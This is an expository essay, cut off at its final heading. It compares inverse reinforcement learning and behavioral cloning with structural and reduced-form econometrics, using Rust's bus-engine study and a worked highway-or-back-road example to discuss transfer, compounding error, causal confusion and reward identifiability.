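# Inferring Rewards or Copying Behavior: The Comparison with Structural and Reduced-Form Econometrics

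## Policies, rewards and the econometric parallel

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward from recorded behavior. The reward is a numerical score for actions under which that behavior is optimal or nearly so. Engineers use IRL when they want a machine to do something that people do well but cannot reduce to a formula, such as driving in traffic. Imitation is a simpler way to learn from the same record. A program learns which action people take in each situation and copies it without inferring their goals. Econometrics, the statistical side of economics, has a similar pair of methods. Reduced-form models summarize how people behave, while structural models infer what people want and expect and derive their behavior from that.

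Structural estimation takes more work, which economists justify largely by its use in predicting behavior after a change. If a government halves a tax, a summary of behavior under the old tax may stop being accurate, while the preferences behind the behavior presumably stay the same. IRL could offer machines a similar advantage. A car with a good estimate of what drivers care about should cope with roads on which nobody recorded a trip. Both fields face the question of whether inferred rewards really provide this advantage, and they can discuss it in the same mathematical terms. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with dynamic discrete choice (DDC), the branch of structural econometrics that infers rewards from sequences of choices, and find nearly the same mathematics under different names.

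### The decision process

The common framework is the Markov decision process, which describes a person making repeated decisions as circumstances change. At each step the person is in a *state* $s$, which includes everything relevant about the present situation, and picks an available *action* $a$. The *dynamics* $p(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$ after that action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a numerical score for taking that action in that state; econometricians call it flow utility or payoff. A *discount factor* $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to the same reward now. Analysts in both fields assume that the person tries to maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards.

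A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Econometricians call it the conditional choice probability and reserve "policy" for government actions.

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, applied this framework to the work of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Zurcher had to decide when each bus should get a new or rebuilt engine. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, and the actions are to keep the engine or replace it. The dynamics describe how many miles a bus adds in a month, with mileage resetting to zero after a replacement. The reward is the negative of a cost. Replacing an engine costs about $8,000 on average, while keeping it incurs running costs that rise with mileage and include Zurcher's own unrecorded estimate of the goodwill the company loses when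 a bus breaks down. Rust inferred the cost function from the replacements in ten years of monthly records on 104 buses. In a footnote he called this solving the "inverse" problem, because operations researchers usually start from a known objective and derive the best replacement rule. Machine-learning researchers introduced IRL under its present name thirteen years later.

In a smaller case that is easier to compute by hand, a driver on the way home reaches a fork and can choose a highway, which takes 10 minutes, or a back road, which takes 14. Each minute of driving gives a reward of −0.5. Rewards are not discounted ($\beta = 1$), but the total stays finite because the trip ends. If each step lasts a minute, the state is the driver's position, and the driver has a choice only at the fork. The total reward is −5 for the highway and −7 for the back road.

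When rewards are counted minute by minute, the travel times belong to the dynamics, because they determine how many steps it takes to get home from the fork, and the dislike of driving belongs to the reward. An analyst could instead assign rewards of −5 and −7 directly to the two turnings. The arithmetic at the fork would be the same, but the rewards, which are supposed to describe the driver, would then include facts about the roads.

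### Choices that look random

A driver who simply maximized reward would take the highway every time, but real choices vary. Among the 1975 GMC buses in Rust's sample, Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from 121,300 to 387,300 miles, so mileage alone did not determine his decision. A theory that predicts a single action in each state gives such data a probability of zero, so an analyst cannot fit it with the usual statistical methods. Both fields therefore need a *behavioral model*, an assumed link between a person's reward and their choices that allows for variation.

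The standard link has two parts. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards, and $V(s)$ for the value of being in state $s$ before the choice. The *soft Bellman equation* ties them together:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_{a} \exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}.$$

The *logit choice rule*, which machine-learning researchers call softmax, turns the values into a policy:

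$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}.$$

In the ordinary Bellman equation, $V(s)$ is the largest of the $Q(s,a)$. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a smoothed version of that maximum. It always exceeds the maximum, by at most $\sigma \log 2$ when there are two actions, and approaches it as the scale $\sigma$ shrinks to zero. In that limit, the policy again picks the best action with certainty. The equation is recursive because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that may follow. For $\beta$ below 1, it still has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution converges to it.

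Let $\sigma = 1$. The two values at the fork are −5 and −7. Under the logit rule, their difference is the log-odds of taking the highway, so the odds are about 7.4 to 1 and the driver takes the highway 88% of the time. The soft value of the fork is $\log(e^{-5} + e^{-7})$, or −4.87, slightly better than the −5 of the highway alone.

The figure of 0.5 per minute is meaningful only relative to $\sigma$. A driver with a penalty of 1 per minute and $\sigma = 2$ would also take the highway 88% of the time. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that choices do not separately reveal the size of the reward and the amount of noise, and analysts in both fields usually fix $\sigma$ at 1 and measure everything else in that unit.

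### Unseen tastes or a bonus for entropy

Econometricians derive these formulas by assuming that the person knows something the analyst does not. In Rust's approach, this is a taste shock $\varepsilon(a)$, added to the value of each action, which the person sees before choosing. Zurcher may have heard an odd noise in an engine, or the driver may want to stop at a shop on the back road. The person picks the action with the largest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, so the choice is not random to them. The analyst has to average over the shocks and can therefore predict only the probability of each action.

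The logit form follows from assuming that the shocks are independent across actions and periods and follow the Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives it step by step. Adding $Q(s,a)$ to a Gumbel shock only shifts the distribution. The largest of several independent Gumbel variables with a common scale is also a Gumbel variable, and if the shocks average zero, its average is the log-sum in the formula for $V(s)$. The probability that a given action has the largest total is its exponentiated value divided by the sum of the exponentiated values of all the actions, which is the logit rule. Econometricians chose this distribution largely for convenience. Normally distributed shocks would be just as plausible, but they give no closed formula for the choice probabilities, so the analyst would have to approximate each one numerically.

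The other derivation has no hidden information in it. Here the person chooses the probabilities themselves and receives, on top of the ordinary reward, a bonus for spreading them out. The bonus is the entropy of the policy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. In each state the person maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a) + H(\pi).$$

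Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1, makes $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ equal to $Q(s,a)$ plus a constant. This is the logit rule again, and substituting it into the objective gives the log-sum. Kang proves that a model with mean-zero shocks of unit scale and a model with an entropy weight of 1 produce the same $Q$, the same policy and the same distribution over observed trajectories when they have the same reward. If the shocks have some other mean, every $Q$ shifts by a constant and the policy does not change.

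The two accounts differ in how they explain the driver's choice at the fork. With an 88% chance of the highway, the expected reward from driving time is −5.24 and the soft value is −4.87. The difference, 0.37, is the entropy of the driver's policy and also the average taste shock on whichever road the driver picks. On the econometric account, the driver takes the back road on days when it has an unseen appeal averaging 2.13, worth a little over four minutes of driving. On the entropy account there is no such appeal, and the 0.37 is what the driver gains from randomizing between the roads. We cannot tell which account is right from a log of states and actions, however long it is.

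Rawat and Rust find the entropy explanation odd as economics, since it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention one way to make sense of it. Matějka and McKay showed in 2015 that people's choices take the logit form if getting information about their options lowers their utility by an amount measured with entropy. But that result covers a single choice, and extending it to a sequence would mean tracking how the person's beliefs change.

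In the original paper on the entropy method, *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) use entropy as a criterion for choosing a model, so they do not need the odd assumption that people have a taste for randomness. They begin with features, which are measurable properties of behavior such as minutes spent driving, and require the model to reproduce the average features in the demonstrations. Many policies usually meet that requirement, so they choose the one with the greatest entropy because this assumes the least beyond what the data show. The entropy is "causal" because each action's uncertainty is conditional only on what has already happened, not on future states that the person could not have known. Their solution has the same recursive form as the soft Bellman equation, for a fixed number of steps and without discounting, with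 the feature weights playing the part of the reward. They also prove, without assuming a taste for randomness, that this predictor has the smallest worst-case logarithmic loss among those that know only the dynamics and the average features.

In the driver's case, the feature is trip time, which averages 10.48 minutes. The maximum-entropy policy with that average takes the highway 88% of the time, and the weight on each minute is −0.5. Fitting Rust's kind of model to the same trips by maximum likelihood gives the same weight. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, show that Rust's estimation procedure and maximum causal entropy IRL agree whenever the reward is a weighted sum of features. Both follow the same gradient, which is the difference between the features in the data and the features the model predicts, and both stop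 when that difference is zero.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed the entropy approach's 2008 predecessor to model drivers' route preferences. Rawat and Rust report that it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the held-out routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. More recently, a team working on Google Maps fitted a route-preference reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, which Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of IRL.

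The equivalence does not hold for every model that uses a softmax. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, applies the softmax to the ordinary $Q$, computed as if all later choices will be optimal. Suboptimal choices therefore count as mistakes that the person does not foresee. This makes no difference when there is only one decision, but when more decisions lie ahead, the same reward can imply different choice probabilities under the two models.

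### Copying the policy or inferring the reward

Suppose a log holds 10,000 of the driver's trips, 8,808 of them by the highway. *Behavioral cloning* uses supervised learning to imitate a policy from recorded state-action pairs. Here that means counting trips, which gives a policy that takes the highway with probability 0.88. In a problem with millions of states, a neural network would replace the count, but the target would still be the policy. The method does not require the recorded actions to be good.

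An analyst using IRL starts from the same frequency and adds assumptions. The logit rule converts 88% into log-odds of 2, which is the difference in reward between the roads. The analyst knows that the roads differ by four minutes and assumes that only minutes matter, so each minute must lower the reward by 0.5. If the roads might also differ in scenery, one frequency could not determine both the effect of a minute and the value of the scenery. In general, many rewards fit the same policy equally well.

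Rawat and Rust compare the difference between structural and reduced-form econometrics to the difference between IRL and imitation. Structural econometrics and IRL infer preferences by assuming that people act rationally on them, while reduced-form econometrics and imitation summarize behavior without that assumption. They also note that in DDC the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ (here, the 88%) is called the "reduced-form model", and that structural estimation tries to invert the policy to recover the rewards (here, the 0.5 per minute) and beliefs that generated it.

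The two fields share methods as well as aims, because one of the main structural estimators begins with something close to behavioral cloning. In the two-step method that Hotz and Miller published in 1993, the analyst first estimates the policy directly from the data, with no theory of why people choose as they do, and then looks for the reward that would explain it. Having the estimated policy means the analyst doesn't have to solve the whole decision problem again for every candidate reward, which is the computationally demanding part of Rust's procedure. The structural analyst has no more data on choices than someone who only copies the behavior, so whatever the reward contains beyond the policy comes from the dynamics and from assumptions about how people choose and what they can care about.

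The parallel is inexact. Econometricians infer rewards chiefly to predict what people will do, while engineers do so chiefly to control a machine. The term "reduced-form" also has more than one meaning. Many applied economists use it for quasi-experimental studies, which estimate the causal effect of an event by comparing people it affected with similar people it did not. Such a study can give a credible estimate of how a toll changed traffic without modeling anyone's preferences, but it differs from a fitted policy. Rawat and Rust use the term for a model that summarizes behavior without inferring the preferences behind it, and the parallel with imitation applies only to that sense.

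### Three kinds of change

The case for inferring a reward rests on *transfer*, the use of a learned reward or policy in an environment whose dynamics differ from those of the demonstrations. The environment can also differ in other ways, and each kind of difference appears in a separate part of the soft Bellman equation.

**Payoffs.** The reward $r(s,a)$ changes but the roads do not, as when a toll is added to the highway. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which is among the highest in the world. The tax has varied too little for researchers to estimate the effect of a cut directly from past data.

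**Dynamics.** The transition law $p(s' \mid s,a)$ changes while the driver's tastes stay the same. For example, roadworks might lengthen the highway trip from 10 minutes to 16. Another example is moving a self-driving car from the city, where engineers inferred its reward, to rural roads, where traffic behaves differently. Rawat and Rust warn that the car may fail there if the inferred reward reflects features of city traffic.

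The **available actions** can change, which shrinks or enlarges the set of options the formulas sum over. For example, the highway closes, or a new bridge opens a third way home. Van der Laan and colleagues' paper shows how to estimate what a decision-maker would achieve after re-optimizing over a restricted set of actions.

A real event can involve more than one kind of change. A toll booth charges the driver and also creates a queue, so it changes both the payoff and the travel time. Any of these changes may also put the driver outside the *support* of the demonstrations, the states and actions that occur in them with positive probability. However many trips are recorded, none will cross a bridge that had not yet been built. The recorded 88% depends jointly on a cost per minute, two travel times and the availability of two roads.

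## When copying behavior is enough and when a reward is needed

If roadworks change one of those travel times, the 88% will probably change too, while the driver's dislike of each minute on the road presumably will not. The case for inferring rewards generalizes from this and has four premises:

1. The person's reward stays the same when the environment changes.
2. An analyst can recover that reward from the recorded behavior, or at least as much of it as matters in the new environment.
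3. The analyst knows the new dynamics.
4. The analyst can solve the new decision problem.

If all four premises hold, the analyst can combine the old reward with the new dynamics to compute a policy for an environment in which nobody has made a choice yet. A clone of the old behavior cannot be used this way, because its training never separated the driver's preferences from the facts about the roads. The second premise needs assumptions of its own, but we can take it as given for now.

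### Marschak and Lucas

Economists made this argument long before machine-learning researchers did. In *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953), Jacob Marschak argued that predicting the effect of a change in conditions requires knowing the structure that produced the observed relationships. He added that if conditions stay as they were, the observed relationships are enough. Koopmans (1949) had given a reason for this, arguing that purely empirical regularities probably hold because the structure underneath them persists. We could deduce the regularities from the structure, but we would need economic theory to infer the structure from the regularities.

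Marschak and Koopmans both belonged to the Cowles Commission, a research group that did much to found modern econometrics. Heckman (1999) traces these ideas from the Commission onwards in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*. In his view, one of the twentieth century's main contributions was an understanding of how to forecast the effects of policies that nobody has yet experienced.

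Robert Lucas gave the argument its best-known form in 1976. The large macroeconomic models of the time used equations that summarized people's past behavior. Lucas pointed out that people adapt their decision rules to the policies in force, so a new policy changes both the rules and the equations that describe them. In the standard example, past data linked high inflation to low unemployment, and some economists wrongly concluded that a government could trade one for the other. Better estimation would not solve the problem, because even the exact equations for the old policy would be wrong under the new one.

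Some economists doubted that causal inference has to start with a structural model. According to Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*, the profession left these questions alone for about thirty years, until Christopher Sims challenged the Cowles group's conclusion that causal inference requires a model and prior notions about the direction of causation.

### Roadworks on the highway

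Suppose roadworks lengthen the highway trip from 10 minutes to 16, while the back road takes 14 as before. A policy cloned from the old trips still takes the highway 88% of the time. An analyst who knows the true reward of −0.5 per minute calculates total rewards of −8 for the highway and −7 for the back road. The log-odds of taking the highway are therefore −1, which the logit rule converts to a probability of 27%.

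| Policy after the roadworks | Share of trips by highway | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of the old trips | 88% | 15.8 minutes |
| Logit rule with the true reward | 27% | 14.5 minutes |
| Faster road every time | 0% | 14.0 minutes |

The clone's 88% exactly matches the driver's old policy, and training it on a million more trips from before the roadworks would not change that figure.

The second and third rows have different uses. An econometrician wants the 27%, because it forecasts what the driver will do. An engineer who wants a car to get people home quickly would use the same reward to pick the back road every time. The engineer only needs to know that the reward penalizes minutes, because any penalty favors the back road. The forecast depends on the size of the penalty, and would be 38% if the analyst had put it at 0.25 per minute.

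The reward also lets the analyst measure how much the roadworks hurt the driver. The soft value of the fork falls from −4.87 to −6.69, a loss equal to 3.6 extra minutes of driving. This is slightly less than the 4.1 minutes added to the average trip. On the taste-shock account, the loss is smaller than the delay because the two roads are now more evenly matched, so the driver can more often choose whichever one appeals that day. Rawat and Rust list this kind of welfare calculation among the things that reduced-form models cannot provide, and a clone could not provide it even if it predicted the 27% correctly.

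### Where the premises can fail

The first premise is an assumption about which part of the problem stays fixed. It is false if a minute in a queue is worse than a minute at full speed. The analyst could give queueing its own weight in the reward, but could not estimate that weight from the old log because it contains no queues.

An analyst who re-solves the problem under new dynamics can predict a driver's choices only if the driver also knows about the change. On the first morning of the roadworks, a driver who has not heard about them still takes the highway 88% of the time. The clone predicts this correctly, but the analyst who re-solves the problem with the 16-minute trip wrongly forecasts 27%. To do better, the analyst would need to model what the driver believes as well as what the driver wants.

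Even for control, a change in dynamics requires more work than a change in payoffs. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, distinguish the two cases. If a toll changes only the reward, the old records still show where each action leads. The analyst can replace the old rewards with the new ones and apply offline reinforcement learning, which computes a policy from a fixed set of records. If the dynamics change, the records no longer reliably show where actions lead, so the analyst has to estimate the transition law, work out how the change alters it and plan with the altered law.

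*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) addresses cases where nobody knows exactly what has changed. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the decision-maker sees only part of the state. The framework treats each possible change as an intervention on a causal model, and the planner keeps a joint belief about the current state and which change has occurred. For a fixed number of steps, the value function remains piecewise linear and convex in that belief, a property that standard POMDP planning relies on. This weakens the third premise, since the planner can work with a belief about the possible changes.

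The last premise is trivial at a fork but not in larger problems. Rawat and Rust note that each round of repeated substitution in the Bellman equation takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. A problem with ten state variables and a grid of 20 values for each has about ten trillion states. For problems with continuous variables, Chow and Tsitsiklis proved in 1989 that the worst-case amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, whatever the algorithm. Neural networks can avoid this exponential growth in some classes of problem by approximating the value function with relatively few parameters, but the resulting solution is approximate.

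### When copying is the better choice

If the roads do not change, none of this work improves on the clone's forecast. Kang and colleagues, whose own method infers rewards, acknowledge that cloning is easier both statistically and computationally, and that it is often enough to reproduce an expert's actions when the dynamics and incentives stay the same.

Their argument compares what each method has to minimize. Both can search over candidate functions $Q$, each of which implies a policy $\pi_Q$ through the logit rule. Cloning minimizes

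$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_Q(a \mid s)\big],$$

which penalizes a candidate for giving low probability to the recorded actions. Their method for IRL adds a second penalty, the squared difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, at one action per state whose reward the analyst assumes to be known. In the idealized case of unlimited data, every $Q$ that solves the IRL problem also solves the cloning problem, but the reverse does not hold. At the fork, cloning accepts any two values that differ by 2, whether −5 and −7 or 0 and −2. IRL must find the pair that also fits the assumed reward and the travel times. An analyst who needs only the 88% gains nothing from that extra work.

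### Clones that know the regime

Kang and colleagues argue that cloning "fundamentally lacks the ingredients" for predicting behavior after a change. This is true of a clone trained in a single environment, but records sometimes cover several *regimes*, periods with different dynamics or incentives. Rawat and Rust accept that reduced-form models can predict the effects of a policy change if past policies varied enough to serve as an input to the model. A clone can use the same kind of input.

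Suppose a log covers years in which the highway trip took 10 minutes, then 12, then 18. The driver took the highway on 88%, 73% and 12% of trips in those periods, so the log-odds were 2, 1 and −2, falling by 0.5 for each added minute. A clone with the highway time as an input can learn this linear relationship and predict log-odds of −1 for a 16-minute trip, or a 27% chance of taking the highway. Without inferring a reward, it reaches the same forecast as the analyst who re-solved the problem.

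The slope of that line is also the driver's reward per minute, because there is only one decision. When more decisions lie ahead, $Q$ includes the value of future choices, so the log-odds need not follow a straight line as the dynamics change. The clone then needs records from more regimes to learn the shape of the response.

The clone also learns the effects of only the kinds of change in its records. Suppose the back road always took 14 minutes until a landslide lengthened it to 18. With the highway back at 10 minutes, a clone whose only input is the highway time still predicts that the driver will take the highway 88% of the time. The structural analyst predicts 98% by assuming that a minute counts the same on either road, but no trip in the log confirms that assumption. If this driver minds a minute on a quiet country road less than a minute on a highway, the structural forecast will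 also be wrong.

The accuracy of the clone's predictions also depends on why the highway time varied. If the highway was slow mainly on rainy days, and the driver also avoids fast roads in the rain, the clone's estimate of the effect of travel time will include the effect of rain. It will then overestimate how many trips roadworks would divert in dry weather. A structural model that leaves out rain makes the same error.

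Where policy has hardly varied, as with the Danish tax on new cars, a regime input is nearly constant, so the clone learns nothing from it. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study in which Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing high tax and used them to simulate other policies. Combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher gas tax left most simulated citizens better off, raised total tax revenue from cars and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. A clone of Danish car buyers could not have produced this forecast, which is only as reliable as the four premises behind it.

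### Errors that compound on unchanged roads

A clone can also go wrong even when the environment stays the same. Supervised learning assumes that the situations a program encounters in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. Ross and Bagnell (2010) point out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a clone's own actions violate this assumption. If the clone steers slightly too far to the right, its next view of the road is one the expert rarely had. It has few training examples of such views, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

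Ross and Bagnell prove that a clone's regret grows at most with the square of the horizon, the number of steps in the task. Regret is the true reward lost by following a policy instead of the best one, and here the expert's policy stands in for the best one. If the clone errs at an average rate $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and each of the $H$ steps is worth at most 1, the bound is of order $\epsilon H^2$.

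The loss grows with the square of the trip's length because a longer trip has more chances for error and more reward to lose after each one. Suppose the clone errs once in 10,000 steps on average, and any error leaves the car in a ditch for the rest of the trip. On a trip of 100 steps, it loses half a step's worth of reward on average. On a trip of 1,000 steps, it loses 48 steps' worth, nearly a hundred times as much.

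One remedy is to keep the expert involved during training. Ross and Bagnell train over several episodes, gradually passing control from the expert to the learned policy. In DAgger, which Ross and colleagues published the following year, the learned policy acts and the expert gives the right action for each state the policy reaches. If the expert can recover from any single error with a small fixed loss, regret grows only in proportion to the horizon. But an analyst who has only a log of past behavior can't use these methods, because they require access to the expert.

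Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the quadratic growth is not inherent in learning from a log. Their result requires the clone to minimize the logarithmic loss given above, which is already common practice. The expert must be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state, and the set $\Pi$ of candidate policies must include the expert's own. With $n$ recorded trips and total reward per trip between 0 and $R$, the regret is then at most

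$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. When each step is worth at most 1, $R$ is at most $H$. The bound therefore grows linearly with the horizon as long as the set of candidates doesn't grow with it too. This is the case when one set of parameters governs every step, as in most applied work.

The proof counts trips rather than steps. The clone and the expert follow the same course until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree on a trip is the same whether we follow the clone or the expert. A trip with a disagreement loses at most $R$. Under the conditions above, the share of trips with any disagreement shrinks as the number of recorded trips grows, however long the trips are. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which starts from a given error rate per step. If that rate stays at one in 10,000, longer trips are more likely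 to contain an error.

Quadratic growth returns if the clone has to learn a separate policy for each step or, in the worst case, if the expert is stochastic. In that worst case, regret falls only with the square root of the number of trips, so a tenfold increase in horizon can require a hundred times as many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general, even one that queries the expert during training. Anyone who chooses by the logit rule is a stochastic expert, so this less favorable result applies to the people in DDC models. The bound is much smaller, however, when every action the expert might take is about equally good.

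Foster and colleagues cloned experts trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated walking robot and on the Atari game BeamRider. With reward rescaled for the length of the task, regret did not increase as the task got longer, and it fell slightly in the Atari game. They warn that their comparison with methods that query the expert may not account for practical complications such as misspecification, where the set of candidate policies does not include the expert's.

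More demonstrations reduce compounding error but, as the roadworks clone shows, they don't help with a change of regime. A learner that knows the dynamics can also reduce compounding error, because it can work out how to get back on the road. Foster and colleagues cite earlier results in which IRL scales better with the horizon when the learner knows the dynamics or can explore them. But this improves performance on the same roads, which is a different advantage from transfer.

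### Copying the wrong cue

Some clones score well on held-out demonstrations and still perform badly, because they have learned to respond to something that only accompanies the expert's actions. Researchers call this *causal confusion*. The main example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is a clone of a human driver that sees both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly from one moment to the next, so the clone learns to brake when the light is on. If it had never seen the dashboard, it would have had to learn to brake in response to pedestrians. When the clone drives on its own and a pedestrian appears, the light is off, so it does not brake.

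De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in several standard control tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the clone's input. Clones with this extra input needed far more demonstrations to perform as well as clones without it, or never did. In Pong, the clone with the extra input predicted the expert's moves in held-out demonstrations more accurately but played the game worse.

They also reproduce results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving simulation, where one clone was given the car's recent path and the other was not. The first predicted held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). When driving, it scored 145 for distance against 269 and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The spread in the collision counts is wide, at 5.7 and 2.6, so that comparison is less secure than the one for distance. Still, the clone that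 was worse at predicting the expert did better on both measures. The misleading cue is so often the previous action that *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats this "copycat problem" separately.

A larger log of the same kind does not fix this, because the light accompanies braking in every additional trip. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of the possible cues, then use evidence from outside the log to choose the subset. They either ask the expert what to do in selected states or run the candidate policies and compare their rewards. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the starting state of each run instead, which avoids the need to query the expert or use a reward. Under the paper's assumptions, the method never discards a cue that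 influences the expert.

A clone that takes the regime as an input may also suffer from causal confusion. It can predict held-out trips from the old regimes well without having learned why the driver changed roads. To test whether it has learned this, we would have to change the travel time and nothing else.

### What a transferring clone must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that performs well under many such changes without retraining. The agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on variables in the environment. A causal model of the environment is a graph of which variables influence which, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The changes are interventions, such as fixing a variable at some value or shifting it by a constant, and they can occur with any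 probability. The agent observes which change has occurred, as a regime-conditioned clone does.

They prove that if the agent chooses optimally under all these interventions, someone who knows the utility function can reconstruct the causal model from the agent's choices alone. The reconstruction covers every variable that affects the utility and works in almost all environments, except a few that are finely tuned. If the agent only stays within some regret of the optimum, the reconstructed model is approximate, and for small regrets its error grows in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

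The fork illustrates how the proof works. Suppose the highway takes 10 minutes when traffic is clear and 20 in a jam, and the back road always takes 14. The agent wants the shortest average trip and cannot see the traffic before choosing, so the highway is better as long as the chance of a jam is below 40%. An outsider who does not know how often jams occur offers the agent a series of altered situations. In each, someone causes a jam with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves the traffic alone. If the agent switches to the back road at $q = 0.25$, the natural chance of a jam, $p$, must satisfy $0.25 + 0.75p = 0.4$, so $p$ is 20%. If the agent may be up to half a minute worse than optimal, it could switch anywhere between about $q = 0.19$ and $q = 0.31$, and the outsider's estimate of $p$ could fall anywhere from 13% to 26%.

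A clone that stayed near-optimal under all these changes would therefore contain the information in a causal model, even if its designers had only trained it to copy. So no training method can guarantee such a clone from data that leave the causal model undetermined. Richens and Everitt give the example of two correlated variables. Records of both do not generally show which causes the other, so they cannot support a guarantee of low regret when either one changes. The driver's original log has a similar gap, because all 10,000 trips share the same two travel times. More trips of the same kind would not fill that gap, but an analyst can fill it with trips from other regimes or with an assumption such as "only minutes matter".

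The theorem concerns agents that handle a very large set of interventions, and a clone might cope with roadworks alone while knowing much less. The theorem also excludes decisions that change the environment the utility depends on. The fork qualifies because one driver's choice of road does not cause the jam, but Zurcher's decisions do not, since replacing an engine resets the mileage. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, and a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, studies them.

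The outsider in the theorem also already knows what the agent wants. Without that knowledge, the outsider could infer from the switch at $q = 0.25$ only that the agent found the two roads equally good at that point. Jams might be rare but very unpleasant to the agent, or common but only a mild nuisance.

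## Which inferred rewards survive a change of dynamics

The second premise of the case for inferring rewards is that the reward, or at least the parts of it that matter in the new environment, can be inferred from recorded behavior. Without further assumptions, this is usually false, because many rewards imply the same choices on the old roads but different choices on new ones.

### Rewards that fit the same choices

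Let $h$ be a *potential*, a function that gives each state a number, and use it to alter the reward:

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s).$$

On average, $r_h$ adds the discounted potential of each state when the driver arrives and subtracts it when the driver leaves. Over a whole trip, these terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which no choice can affect. The soft Bellman equation gives the same result. If $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ solve it for $r$, then $Q(s,a)-h(s)$ and $V(s)-h(s)$ solve it for $r_h$. Subtracting $h(s)$ from the value of every action in a state doesn't change the log-odds between actions, so the policy stays the same. Rewards that differ in this way are *shaping-equivalent*. The name comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding potentials to a reward to help a machine learn faster, which Ng, Harada and Russell analyzed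 in 1999.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that under the logit rule no other rewards fit. Take a policy that gives every action some probability, and any function $v$ of the state. Exactly one reward implies that policy and has $v$ as its value function:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

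The policy therefore gives no information about the value function. This is consistent with the number of unknowns. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to infer, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. If we sorted Zurcher's buses into 100 mileage bands, we would have to infer 200 rewards from 100 replacement probabilities.

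For the driver, one possible potential is zero at home, at the fork and on the back road, and changes steadily along the highway. Using it moves part of the highway's penalty from the minutes spent driving to the turn onto the highway. Each highway minute now has a reward of $-c$, and the turn has a one-off reward of $10c-5$, so a ten-minute trip still totals −5. The table gives the predicted share of trips by highway for four values of $c$.

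| Cost per highway minute | One-off reward for the turning | Old roads | Toll worth 1 unit | Roadworks (16 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 88% | 73% | 88% |
| 0.25 | −2.5 | 88% | 73% | 62% |
| 0.5 (the true reward) | 0 | 88% | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | +5 | 88% | 73% | 2% |

The roadworks add six minutes to the driver's time on the highway, so the log-odds of taking it become $2-6c$. Since $c$ can be any number, we can get any forecast by choosing among the rewards that fit the old trips perfectly.

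The equivalence breaks because $r_h$ includes an average of $h$ over next states, and that average uses the old dynamics. Under a new transition law $p'$, the potentials no longer cancel. Each action keeps a residue of

$$\beta \sum_{s'} \big[p(s' \mid s,a) - p'(s' \mid s,a)\big]\, h(s'),$$

which an optimizer treats as real reward. The residue is zero for actions that still lead where they used to, and for a potential that is the same in every state. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason why IRL can fail to produce rewards that work under changed dynamics.

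### The copied policy as a reward

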